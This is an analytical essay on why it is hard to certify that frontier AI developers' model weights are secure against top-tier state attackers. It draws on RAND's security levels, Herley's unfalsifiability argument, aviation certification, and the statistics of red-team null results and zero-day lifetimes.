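# Why resistance to top-tier attackers is so hard to certify

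## What a high security level claims and what a certificate would have to show

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it acquires in training, and they hold most of what its developer paid for. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other computers, without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. Security specialists and officials therefore want to know how well the leading developers protect these files, above all against the intelligence services of the most capable states, and whether anyone could certify that the protection is good enough. Certification here means an assessor's formal statement that a system meets a stated claim, which third parties such as regulators or customers may rely on. This is difficult largely because a developer can show which security measures it has installed far more easily than it can show that a state would fail to get past them.

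On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two unnamed people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3 (SL-3) on a five-level scale from RAND, a research organisation with long ties to national security work. Faisal (2026) explained in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that a developer at level 3 can keep out criminal syndicates but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers who work for a government. Brianna Rosen, who once served on the National Security Council and has since examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters said it could not independently verify the report.

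Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, but did not claim that it could stop a leading state. According to the Greek journalist Κυανούρας (*OpenAI και Anthropic*, 2026), the company accepts that it needs to invest more against advanced state threats. Its August 2026 risk report had already excluded such attackers from what its safeguards cover. Anthropic and its critics therefore disagree mainly about what an assessor has to see before a rating counts, and hardly at all about how well the company could resist top-tier attackers.

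The objection is stronger against some ratings than others. An outsider can sometimes establish that a developer falls short of a high level, as with level 5, which RAND (2024) described as something no organisation could yet achieve. But only an assessor with inside access can establish whether a company is at level 3 or slightly below it, because that depends on how many employees can reach the weights, who approves and monitors their access, and whether a second layer of defence would hold if the outer one failed. The objection also applies more strongly to good ratings than to bad ones, because an assessor who cannot reliably place a company just under level 3 without access certainly cannot certify it at level 4.

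### Why one copy is enough

Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, large stores of data and unpublished know-how. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights skips all of that but still needs the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the thief might work out the architecture from the weights.

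Theft by copying also leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice it, and a copy cannot be recalled once it is out. By RAND's count, models that were among the most capable of their time had leaked irreversibly at least once by 2024, and arguably twice. A payment company can lose a small share of its transactions to fraud every year and still call its system secure, but a developer whose weights are stolen once has lost them completely, even if it had kept them safe for years. Any claim about the weights' security therefore has to cover the whole period in which they are worth stealing.

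In other respects, weights favour the defender. The files run to terabytes, which makes them slow to move and easier to monitor. Most uses of a model do not require anyone to read the whole file, so a developer can keep the copies in a few places and allow access only through narrow interfaces. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's scale to an asset that is much harder to protect, the techniques and design know-how behind the models. These are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and can leak through a conference talk. A certificate for the weights would not cover them, though a competitor with enough computing power might find them almost as valuable as the weights.

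### Five classes of attack, five levels of defence

RAND's scale starts by sorting attackers' operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the resources and skills behind them. Each class includes the abilities of all the classes below it. Because the classes apply to individual operations, a capable hacking group on a low-priority job may fall into OC2, and the same intelligence service can mount an OC4 operation against one target and an OC5 operation against another. RAND then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of operation that a system can withstand, and gives a benchmark for each level that lists the minimum controls such a system would have.

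| Class and level | Operations in the class | RAND's wording for the level | Some controls the benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | "can likely thwart" | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic encryption of the weights |
| OC2, SL2 | Professional individual hackers; capable groups making a moderate effort | "can likely thwart most" | Weights kept only on servers, central key management, external security reviews |
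| OC3, SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees | "can likely thwart" | Interfaces that hinder copying, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, two independent security layers |
| OC4, SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | "can likely thwart most" | Hardware limits on the rate of output, confidential computing, four independent layers |
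| OC5, SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give priority | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" | A completely isolated network, formal verification of key hardware, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

(Confidential computing is a hardware technique that keeps data protected even while a processor is working on them.)

The top two classes are far apart. OC4 covers what leading states do routinely, and the top cyber-capable nations can run more than a hundred such operations a year. OC5 covers operations in which up to about a thousand specialists, with expertise years ahead of anything public, spend years and up to $1 billion on a single target. They can also draw on the state's legal cover and its access to communications networks. "Top priority" here refers to the few cyber operations that a state ranks highest. It does not mean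 that stealing the weights matters as much to the state as the government's survival, though people who argue about SL5 sometimes read it that way and misunderstand each other.

RAND also words the top level differently. Up to SL4, it describes a system that can likely thwart the attackers in question, or most of them. For SL5, it describes a system that someone could plausibly *claim* thwarts most of them. The weaker wording is honest but odd to certify, because showing that a claim is plausible takes quite different evidence from showing that it is true. RAND added that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and that a developer would probably need help from the national security community to implement all the SL5 measures.

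### How RAND made the scale

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts (the report's conclusion counts 31). Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. Six were government specialists in information security, six came from the security industry, and six were independent AI experts and specialists in insider threats. From the interviews and the published literature, the researchers compiled 38 attack vectors, which are ways of reaching the weights or getting closer to them, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. They included a vector if they found a successful real-world case, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it nascent but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had no public evidence.

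The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score is the rough likelihood that a single operation of that class could carry out the attack and get closer to the weights by doing so, given the attacker's willingness to accept the cost and risk. The researchers revised the scores over several rounds and held workshops where the experts could debate. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published figures are judgments of where expert opinion centred rather than exact averages.

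These scores largely determined where each control went. A control against an attack vector entered the benchmark for the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on that vector. On eight vectors, all attackers up to OC3 scored 1, and only OC4 or OC5 scored higher. This is why some controls appear only at the top of the scale and why, as RAND remarked, many companies may never have thought about these attacks.

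The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with roughly SL1 security, although where an attack targets a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the company is assumed to have it. They therefore measure how exposed an ordinary company is, not whether an OC5 operation would still succeed against a developer that had installed everything in the SL5 benchmark. For that second question, RAND relied on general consultation with its experts, without a comparable table of scores. This matters for certification because the method gives good grounds for thinking that each control on the list addresses a real danger, but much weaker grounds for thinking that the whole list is enough.

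Across all the attack vectors, the experts disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5, the top of the scale, than about OC1 to OC3. They argued little about ordinary digital intrusion but a lot about physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. They also disagreed widely about side-channel attacks, in which a spy reads secrets from a machine's timing, power use or emissions, and about whether some attackers have ready access to large stocks of zero-days, the vulnerabilities that vendors and defenders do not yet know about.

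RAND found the same pattern for the levels. Experts agreed closely on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2, disagreed on some details of SL3, and disagreed widely on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation. With experts this divided, it is hard to see how an assessor could rely on their judgement to certify a system against OC5. Experts also agreed more on which measures belonged in each benchmark than on which of them contributed most to security, so an assessor who finds one control missing has no agreed way to judge how much security is lost.

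### Evidence of controls and evidence of outcomes

A security level has two descriptions that do not match. RAND defines the level by which attackers fail, but the benchmark for the level is a list of controls, and only expert judgement connects the list to that outcome. RAND acknowledged this, calling the benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and saying that working out which real systems meet the levels was a "challenging and even controversial task". In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise called their own version of the scale descriptive rather than prescriptive. When a newspaper reports that a company is "at SL3", a reader can take this as a statement about the company's controls or about the criminals it would defeat, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

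If a developer requires two people to approve any access to the weights, it can show that the control is present by producing the policy, the software that enforces it and a sample of last year's accesses, each with two approvers' names. Outcome-based assurance is evidence that attacks fail. Here it would have to show that capable attackers with money and a free choice of method tried to get the weights and failed. Attackers can succeed even when the access records are perfect, for instance because they control both approvers' laptops or because somebody left a less protected copy of the weights on another server. RAND also gives the example of the stray copy, and warns that extra investment against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another.

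Some parts of the benchmarks come closer to measuring outcomes. They include tests by outsiders from SL2 upwards, an elite red team (a group hired to attack the system) from SL3 upwards and, at SL4, both automated and manual attempts to extract the weights. But each of these counts as just another measure on the list, so an auditor who ticks it off confirms only that someone made the attempt.

There is still a serious case for certifying controls. Auditors can inspect them, two auditors should reach much the same finding, and a developer that fails knows what to fix. An inspector has much less to check when a developer merely claims that attackers will fail. RAND has also studied compliance regimes that enforce the adoption of security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors, and it counts verification of compliance among the four elements these regimes depend on.

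The case for certification is strongest where a control's design limits the outcome regardless of who the attacker is. The SL4 benchmark includes a hardware limit on the rate at which data can leave the system that stores the weights. If the file is one terabyte and the limit is 10 kilobytes per second, the whole file would take a hundred million seconds, or a little over three years, to leave through that channel. Even an attacker with a billion-dollar budget and many zero-days couldn't shorten that time without defeating the limiter itself. An assessor who has examined the hardware can therefore say something definite about the outcome without guessing how skilled the attacker is. RAND's interviewees disagreed strongly about this measure, however. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal service, while others thought it ineffective and ruinous to legitimate use. The calculation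 also covers only one channel and doesn't apply to someone who carries out a storage device.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* extends this approach to a whole facility. It proposes purpose-built SL5 data centres for running trained models, with strictly partitioned systems, data diodes (links that carry data in one direction only) and communication protocols with mathematically proven properties. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and this proposal turns part of the missing research into a design. The trade-off is limited connectivity and fixed software. If someone builds such a facility, an assessor will be able to cite proofs that the designs of its most important components meet their specifications. The assessor will still have to establish by other means whether those specifications cover everything an OC5 attacker might do, and whether the finished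 building matches the design.

### The claim in a form that could be wrong

To be worth anything to the people who rely on it, a certificate needs a claim that could turn out false. "Secure against nation-states" is too loose for that. A usable version says that an attacker of class C, trying for a time T, obtains a copy of the weights with a probability of at most p:

P(an attacker of class C steals the weights within time T) ≤ p

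RAND's levels specify C in some detail, leave T open and express p in words such as "likely" and "most". An informal reading of SL5 among people who debate AI security is that a top-priority operation by a leading state would have an 80 to 90 percent chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. That makes C an OC5 operation, T two years and p between 0.1 and 0.2. These figures are not RAND's, but they are a fair attempt to say what the level might mean, and their main use is to show how much a certificate would have to establish.

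A p of 0.2 is a one-in-five chance of losing the weights. Many people who read "protected against nation-states" on a certificate would probably expect the protection to be much closer to certain.

RAND's feasibility scores refer to a single operation, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If one OC5 operation succeeds with a probability of 0.15 and two states try independently, the chance that at least one of them gets the weights is 1 − 0.85², or about 28 percent. With three states it is 39 percent. A certificate that gave the probability for one operation without stating how many to expect would overstate the system's security. A certificate would also have to specify whose operations it covers. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret, and RAND warns that protecting the weights will be significantly harder for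 a developer in a country whose own services have a history of operating against domestic targets.

The length of the period, T, matters in a similar way. If the risk stays constant, an 80 to 90 percent chance of holding out for two years becomes a 57 to 77 percent chance over five. The risk may well change, since attackers develop new methods and developers improve their defences. A model also loses value as better ones appear, so a developer could reasonably argue for a short T. It would have to make that argument openly, because a reader who sees only the percentage will not know that it covers a limited period.

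A claim of this kind also requires more precision than the existing evidence has. If there were forty independent ways to steal a set of weights, each with a half-percent chance of success over the two years, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 18 percent, nearly all the risk that the loose reading of SL5 allows. To certify that figure by combining the routes, an assessor would have to know that the list of routes was complete and distinguish a half-percent route from a two-percent one in all forty cases. If every route were at two percent, the total would be 55 percent. Experts who place attacks on a five-point scale, and who disagree most about these attackers, cannot make such distinctions.

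The form is still useful for weaker attackers, but the problems grow as C increases. At OC1 and OC2, attacks are frequent and familiar, experts agree on what stops them, and an assessor can compare a developer with many similar organisations.

### Who asks for such assurance

Current rules require much less than this. Under the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that helps developers show compliance with the AI Act, developers of the most advanced models state which threat actors their security is meant to stop. The list must include insiders and non-state outside attackers, along with any others the developer expects, which leaves the developer considerable room to decide whether to include states. California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised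 transfer by people inside or outside the company, but it sets no class of attacker that they must withstand. Developers' own frameworks tie security measures to what a model can do and often name the attackers to keep out, but when RAND looked at them in 2024, they did not yet contain concrete plans for the measures. Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires proof that a leading state would fail, and developers write the commitments in their frameworks themselves. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, as saying that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". In the same article, Rosen said better protection would take isolation from outside networks, stronger supply-chain controls and tighter limits on what employees can reach. A law could require all of these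 measures, and an inspector could check them, without anyone estimating p.

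## What can be inferred from attacks that failed

An assessor who wants to estimate p could start by paying skilled people to attack the system. If one of them obtained the weights, the developer would know it had a problem. If they all failed, the assessor would have a null result, which is a test or a period of monitoring in which nobody saw an attack succeed. Developers are more likely to have this kind of evidence than any other, since a company that has gone years without a known theft already has some. Its value depends on how likely the attacks were to succeed and on whether future attackers will behave like past ones.

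### Why security requirements accumulate

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that no observation can show that a system is secure, although a successful attack shows that it is insecure. This is because "secure" is a claim about the future. A system with a clean record may be able to withstand every attack to come, or it may have a flaw that nobody has used yet, and the record looks the same in both cases.

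The argument depends on the prediction having no deadline. A prediction that a six-character password will be guessed can be confirmed but never refuted, because the guess may always come later. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that does not show that it will never be guessed.

Herley concludes from this that nobody can refute the claim that a security control is necessary. Calling a control such as two-person approval necessary means claiming that every system that will never lose its weights has that control. To refute this, a critic would have to produce a system that lacks the control and will never lose its weights. But nobody can observe that a system will never lose its weights, so nobody can produce the counterexample. The proof works for any control, including a useless one.

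A single theft from a system that has a full set of controls refutes the claim that those controls are *sufficient*. A new attack can therefore show that a list of security requirements was too short, but no event can show that it was too long, so the lists grow. Herley's example is the ordinary advice on passwords, where each rule counters a real attack but people cannot follow all the rules together. Someone with 100 accounts who gives each one its own random password of moderate strength has to remember 4,525 random bits, which is about as hard as memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi.

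Requirements can also outlive the reasons for them. In *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, Herley quotes an account that traces regular password changes to US defence contractors, who roughly calculated that their mainframe would need several months to try every possible password. Organisations went on demanding the changes long after anyone used such a mainframe. When researchers finally ran an experiment, they could easily guess many of the new passwords from the old ones.

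RAND's benchmarks are open to the same criticism. A developer that believes SL5 needs only six independent layers, rather than the eight that the benchmark specifies, cannot show this by operating safely with six for any length of time. The asymmetry may also help explain why RAND's experts agreed more easily on which measures belonged on the list than on which mattered most. Herley cites a survey of 231 security experts who also differed greatly over the importance of common advice to users.

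Even the weaker claim that a control improves security is hard to test by comparing thefts at developers with and without it. Finding no difference would not show that the control is useless. It may help only in a rare kind of attack, as lifeboats help only when a ship sinks. Attackers may also have ignored the route it protects because another was easier. And if an attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers would need to follow millions of users for several years to detect any effect. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so an assessor would learn almost nothing from comparing them.

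A certificate is easier to refute than a list of requirements, because it claims that the defences are sufficient. If it says "No attacker of class C will steal the weights within two years", a theft in that period would prove it wrong. However, Herley assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it happens, which is doubtful when a thief only has to copy a file. A clean record also covers the full two years only once the certificate expires, too late to inform the people who relied on it.

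### Tests that a claim could fail

Herley took the argument further with Paul van Oorschot, a computer scientist at Carleton University, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*. They argue that security researchers often justify measures by how reasonable the underlying assumptions sound, without checking the results. They cite the rule that passwords must contain capitals, digits and special characters. Two researchers proposed it in 1978, assuming it would push people towards random strings. Hardly anyone checked for about three decades, and when researchers did, they found that it had not worked. In a 2017 interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness*, Herley said that mistakes were to be expected, but that going decades without feedback was avoidable.

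The two authors also rule out one way around the problem. A mathematical proof can give certainty about a model of a system, but whether the real system fits the model is a question of observation, and no proof can settle it. (Such proofs are still useful, because they narrow the doubt to a few stated assumptions.)

Herley and van Oorschot recommend severe tests, meaning tests that a claim would probably fail if it were false. Scientists place most trust in claims that have survived determined attempts to refute them. For model weights, a failed attack is therefore little evidence of security unless it had a real chance of succeeding. Herley and van Oorschot reject the argument that security should be exempt from such testing because it faces thinking opponents. Pathogens also evolve in response to treatment, and medical researchers still run trials.

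Other researchers think this approach relies too heavily on refutation. Spring, Moore and Pym (2017) argue in *Practicing a Science of Security* that philosophers of science have largely moved on from refutation, and that biologists and sociologists seldom work with claims that a single observation could overturn. Biologists and sociologists combine experiments with case studies and explanations of how a mechanism works. Meteorology is also widely accepted as a science, even though meteorologists cannot create hurricanes to study them.

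This reply is fair but incomplete. An assessor can let a clean test raise confidence by some amount without treating it as proof. But to put a number on the risk in a certificate, the assessor needs to know how much confidence to add, and Spring and colleagues do not offer a way to work that out.

### The case of aircraft

Aviation is the best argument that certification does not require proof. Regulators certify airliners and millions of people fly in them, although no test has ever shown that an airliner is safe. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a failure that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable", meaning a probability on the order of one in a billion or less per flight hour. No single failure, however unlikely, may cause such an event.

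A limit of one failure per billion hours is less strict than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) noted in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Since each aircraft has many critical systems, the requirement does not seem unreasonable.

Nobody could confirm it by testing, though. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. They showed that this observer should put the probability of a further t hours without failure at

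t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running for another thousand without one. An observer would need to have seen a billion hours without failure to infer an even chance of another billion, and that would take a single machine about 114,000 years. Someone who tests for only a thousand hours and wants to end up confident of a million essentially has to believe before testing that the program will last a million.

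Instead of requiring tests on that scale, the FAA tells engineers to assume that any single part will fail, provide backups, separate them so that one failure doesn't cause the next, and leave margins for conditions nobody foresaw. For complex systems, where the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible or impractical, manufacturers can use "development assurance", a systematic effort to find and correct errors in the requirements, the design and the finished product. Manufacturers also calculate probabilities, but the FAA treats these as a supplement to engineering judgement. An assessor following this model could inspect an AI developer's design, draw on what the security profession has learned, and certify the design without claiming that any test had proved it secure.

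In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini recalled that their earlier paper had roughly paraphrased the aviation industry's software standard as requiring a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove that a manufacturer had achieved it, accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification". Some readers called this a caricature, but two decades after that paper, Littlewood and Strigini still thought that nobody could justify such extreme claims before a system went into service. Aviation is therefore a precedent for certifying without proof, but not for knowing in advance that the certified failure probability is correct.

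### How many failed attacks it would take

The statistics of failed attacks are just as unforgiving. Suppose that each attempt to steal the weights succeeds with the same probability s, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is then (1 − s)ⁿ. An assessor who works at 95 percent confidence rules out every value of s for which a clean record would have had less than a 5 percent chance. The highest value that remains is the solution of (1 − s)ⁿ = 0.05, which is

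s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all of which failed | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Three exercises in which every attack fails might cost a developer a great deal of money, yet at 95 percent confidence they rule out only success rates above 63 percent. Half of all attackers could still be able to steal the system's weights. Lowering the bound to 1 percent takes 299 attempts without a success. When the number of failed attempts, n, is large, the bound is about 3/n, so lowering it tenfold takes about ten times as many attempts.

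To support the 80 to 90 percent figure in the informal reading of SL5, an assessor would need 14 to 29 attacks, each a full OC5 operation, and all of them would have to fail. At RAND's upper figure of $1 billion per operation, even 14 would cost $14 billion, and the results would be evidence about only one developer's system as it stood at the time.

A developer who objects that the bound is pessimistic by design may quote a best guess alongside the 63 percent, since the two figures measure different things. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this best guess, which they used to judge software development methods by their track records. An observer with no initial opinion who has seen n successes in n trials should expect the next trial to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a defence that has held three times out of three, this is 80 percent. But that is the chance of holding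 against a fourth attempt of the same kind, and it still leaves a one-in-five chance of losing the weights.

Developers may be able to run far more attempts in future by automating them. In software testing, Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests practical, and that other doubts then became more important, such as whether the test equipment was trustworthy. In security, too, running many attempts is easier than making them varied, and the formula doesn't account for variety. It would give the same 1 percent for 299 runs of one automated attack as for 299 different operations by different intelligence services.

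### Opponents who adapt

Littlewood and Strigini warn that test results can successfully predict reliability only if the test cases statistically represent the conditions the system will meet in use. They add that nobody knew how to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another. Aircraft engineers can largely meet this condition. They know a lot about gusts, ice, lightning and bird strikes, and the FAA requires them to consider outside conditions only up to the severity that standards and precedent have established. These hazards don't change in response to what the manufacturer tested, so knowledge of them stays valid from one design to the next and can fill much of the gap that testing leaves.

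An adaptive attacker chooses what to do based on what the defender has done. The FAA's guidance leaves such attackers out, since its definition of an external event "does not cover sabotage or other similar intentional acts". Aviation handles hostile electronic interference separately. A proposed rule (FAA, 2024) would require manufacturers to identify, assess and mitigate the safety risks from it. Chemical Facility Security News (2026) reported in June that the agency had not yet submitted a final rule for approval and was still issuing special conditions on cybersecurity instead. So the one-in-a-billion standard that people cite as a model for AI security was written for accidents.

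How often a fault causes trouble by chance is a poor guide to how often it will do so once somebody is looking for it. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A manufacturer worried about accidents can reasonably ignore most of these faults, but an attacker who discovers one can trigger it on purpose right away.

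If a developer's systems have forty possible routes in, one of them open, and ten test teams each pick a route at random, there is a 78 percent chance that all ten miss the open one and the developer records ten clean exercises. A patient attacker who tries all forty is certain to get in. The exercises gave a valid estimate of how often a random attempt succeeds, but attackers have no reason to choose routes at random.

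Adaptation also undermines calculations that multiply probabilities. An operation with an independent, even chance of getting past each of eight security layers would get past all eight about 0.4 percent of the time. But if one administrator's account can switch off every layer, the attacker needs only that account, and the chance of getting past all eight is at least the chance of stealing it. Independence is hard to achieve even without an opponent. In experiments that Littlewood and Strigini describe, separate teams wrote versions of the same program, and the versions failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone.

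A test shows how a system held up during a particular few weeks, but developers change their software, staff and hardware all the time, and an attacker can also wait for those changes. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix one fault may introduce another, with no limit on how bad the new one is, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in the repair is a long run without failures. A developer that responds properly to a successful test attack therefore has a better system but has to start counting failed attacks again. Progress also slows as testing continues. In one set of data from a command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

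Finally, attackers learn from failed attempts and sometimes from the assessment itself. An attacker that fails to get in through a developer's email may learn which monitoring product the company uses, then buy the same product and practise against it. This changes its chance of success on the second attempt, whereas the formula assumes that the chance stays the same. A certificate that describes exactly what the assessors tested also helps attackers infer what was left untested. A developer cannot keep all of that detail secret, because customers and regulators need it to judge the certificate.

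### How much a null result should change an assessor's mind

None of this makes a failed attack worthless, and there is a simple way to calculate its worth. Let the "problem" be a route by which an attacker of the relevant class could steal the weights. Before the test, the assessor thinks that such a problem exists with probability π. If it exists, the test reveals it with probability q. A test can come back clean in two ways:

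- The problem exists and the test misses it, with probability π(1 − q).
- There is no problem, with probability 1 − π. (This assumes that the testers never report a theft they did not achieve.)

The probability that the problem exists after a clean test is the first of these divided by their sum:

P(problem | null result) = π(1 − q) / (π(1 − q) + 1 − π)

If a test has probability q of finding a problem that exists, a null result multiplies the odds that there is a problem by 1 − q. If q is 0.9, the odds fall to a tenth of what they were. If q is zero, the odds do not change, however expensive the test or skilled the testers.

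| Belief in a problem before the test (π) | After a null result, q = 0.1 | After a null result, q = 0.5 | After a null result, q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 11% | 2% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% |
| 90% | 89% | 82% | 47% |

Suppose a developer and a critic both start out believing there is a 50 percent chance that a system has a problem. They agree on every fact about an exercise, including who took part, how long it lasted, what they tried and that they failed. The developer thinks the team had a 90 percent chance of finding a problem if there was one, and the critic thinks it had a 10 percent chance. After the exercise, the developer puts the chance that a problem exists at 9 percent and the critic puts it at 47 percent. More details of the exercise will not bring them together unless those details bear on how likely the team was to find an existing problem.

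An assessor can estimate q for ordinary attackers by planting weaknesses in a system and counting how many the testers find. Criminals mostly reuse methods that victims and investigators have already described, so the assessor knows what kinds of weakness to plant. This does not work for top-tier attackers, because the assessor cannot plant a kind of weakness that only those attackers know about. The assessor would have a reliable q for familiar weaknesses but would have to guess how well it applies to unfamiliar ones. For weaknesses outside the scope of the test, q is zero because the testers do not look for them.

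Running more tests helps only if they miss different things. If each test has a 10% chance of finding a problem that exists, it would take 22 independent tests that find nothing to cut the odds of a problem to a tenth of what they were. A team that comes back each year with the same methods and the same rules about what it may touch will probably miss the same problems, so its later tests will add little evidence.

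A developer can also lower π before testing by providing evidence about its controls. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that good engineering practice is evidence that a system may have no faults at all, but not evidence for any particular failure rate. Similarly, an inspection that finds the right controls in place can make it more plausible that no open route exists, without showing how often attacks would succeed if there is one. For level 3 and below, assessors might broadly agree on how far such an inspection should lower π. But RAND's experts were so divided about the top of the scale that some would start from opposite ends of the table, and even a very good test, with q at 0.9, would leave them with probabilities of 2 percent and 47 percent that an open route exists.

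### Attackers have budgets too

The argument so far has assumed an attacker who can try every route and wait as long as necessary, which no real organisation can do. Herley, though sceptical, wrote that adaptation is "seldom cost-free", and that probabilistic methods become very useful in practice once analysts assume realistic limits on attackers' knowledge and resources. He also suggested making empty claims testable by stating the conditions under which they should hold. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is not such a condition, because people can always say that the attacker in a test was not motivated enough. RAND's classes are more testable because they give rough figures for money, staff and time.

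If one of the forty routes is open and each costs $2 million to investigate properly, an attacker with $10 million can investigate five. If nothing distinguishes the open route from the outside, the attacker has a 5 in 40, or 12.5 percent, chance of finding it. This holds however the attacker adapts within that budget. A developer could test the claim by giving a test team the same $10 million and the same information. The test would then resemble the real attack, though establishing a low success rate would still take many such teams. The weak point is the assumption about what the attacker can see from outside. An attacker who can tell that thirty of the routes are hopeless would have a 50 percent chance of finding the open one with the same money.

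The limit on money does not help against an OC5 operation, because its $1 billion budget would pay for all forty routes more than ten times over, and no developer would give a test team that much. Time may be a more useful limit, since even a rich state needs time to place a recruit in a trusted job or to tamper with hardware before delivery. If the shortest route to the weights took three years and the weights were worth stealing for only two, the developer could reasonably claim resistance for those two years, even against a state free to choose any route. But the developer would first have to know which route was shortest.

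## Vulnerabilities the defenders do not know about

A developer cannot tell which route to the weights is shortest if some routes run through flaws that only an attacker knows about. RAND's experts disagreed about how many of these flaws, called zero-days, the strongest attackers hold in reserve. Outsiders cannot inspect the reserves, but researchers can estimate their size indirectly. The estimates matter for certification because a zero-day may let an attacker past a control that an auditor found no fault with.

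### How attackers gain and lose a zero-day

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Ablon and Bogart (2017), cites estimates that programmers leave 3 to 20 bugs in every 1,000 lines of code and that thorough review cuts that number by a factor of 10 to 100. At those rates, a product with ten million lines would still contain between 300 and 20,000 bugs after thorough review. Not every bug weakens security, and attackers cannot exploit every weakness, but plenty of exploitable ones may remain.

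People find these flaws by studying the code or by "fuzzing", which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. The finder can then report the flaw to the vendor, often for a reward, keep it secret for use in attacks, or sell it to someone who will do so, usually for more than the vendor would pay. An attacker also needs an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. In the collection that Ablon and Bogart studied, the median time from finding a flaw to having a working exploit was 22 days.

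Attackers use zero-days mainly on organisations that install security updates promptly, since older, published flaws are enough against the rest. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iran's nuclear programme, relied on four zero-days in Microsoft products. An attacker would likely need zero-days against a frontier AI developer with good security.

An attacker can lose a zero-day in several ways. Somebody else may find the flaw and report it, or a programmer may mention the bug on a mailing list without realising that it affects security. Sometimes the vendor rewrites that part of the product and removes the flaw without knowing it was there, though an exploit for it still works against anyone running an old version. Some flaws are never fixed because the vendor has stopped maintaining the product.

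### Why scans and patch records cannot count them

A vulnerability scanner checks a system against a list of known flaws. Zero-days are by definition not on the list, so a clean scan is no evidence about them.

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption library that much of the web relied on, and it could expose a server's private keys. It went unnoticed for years until a Google researcher and a Finnish security company independently found it within days of each other in 2014. Before then, an organisation could have installed every available update and passed every scan while running a vulnerable server.

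Records of past patches include only the flaws that someone has found. A long list may mean that the programmers were careless or that many people looked for flaws, and more people search popular products. The records are also incomplete. Vendors fix some flaws without announcing them, and OpenSSL's own records credit only one of Heartbleed's two discoverers.

### One private collection

Ablon and Bogart obtained data on 207 exploits, covering 2002 to 2016, from a group of vulnerability researchers they called BUSBY. Some of the group's members had worked for nation-states, and nation-states used many of its products, so the collection reasonably represents part of a state's arsenal. The group had already removed some 20 to 30 exploits that it considered too sensitive to share. More than half of the flaws in the data were still unknown to the public when the period ended.

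Ablon and Bogart had good enough dates for 127 of the exploits to estimate how long each would last, from the day BUSBY found the flaw to the day it became public. The average was 6.9 years (95 percent confidence interval: 5.4 to 8.8 years). A quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. They found no feature, such as the operating system or whether the source code was open, that clearly predicted a long or short life, though the sample was small.

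They obtained the average by assuming that the risk of losing an exploit stays constant over time. On that assumption, the chance that an exploit is still secret after t years is

e^(−t/6.9)

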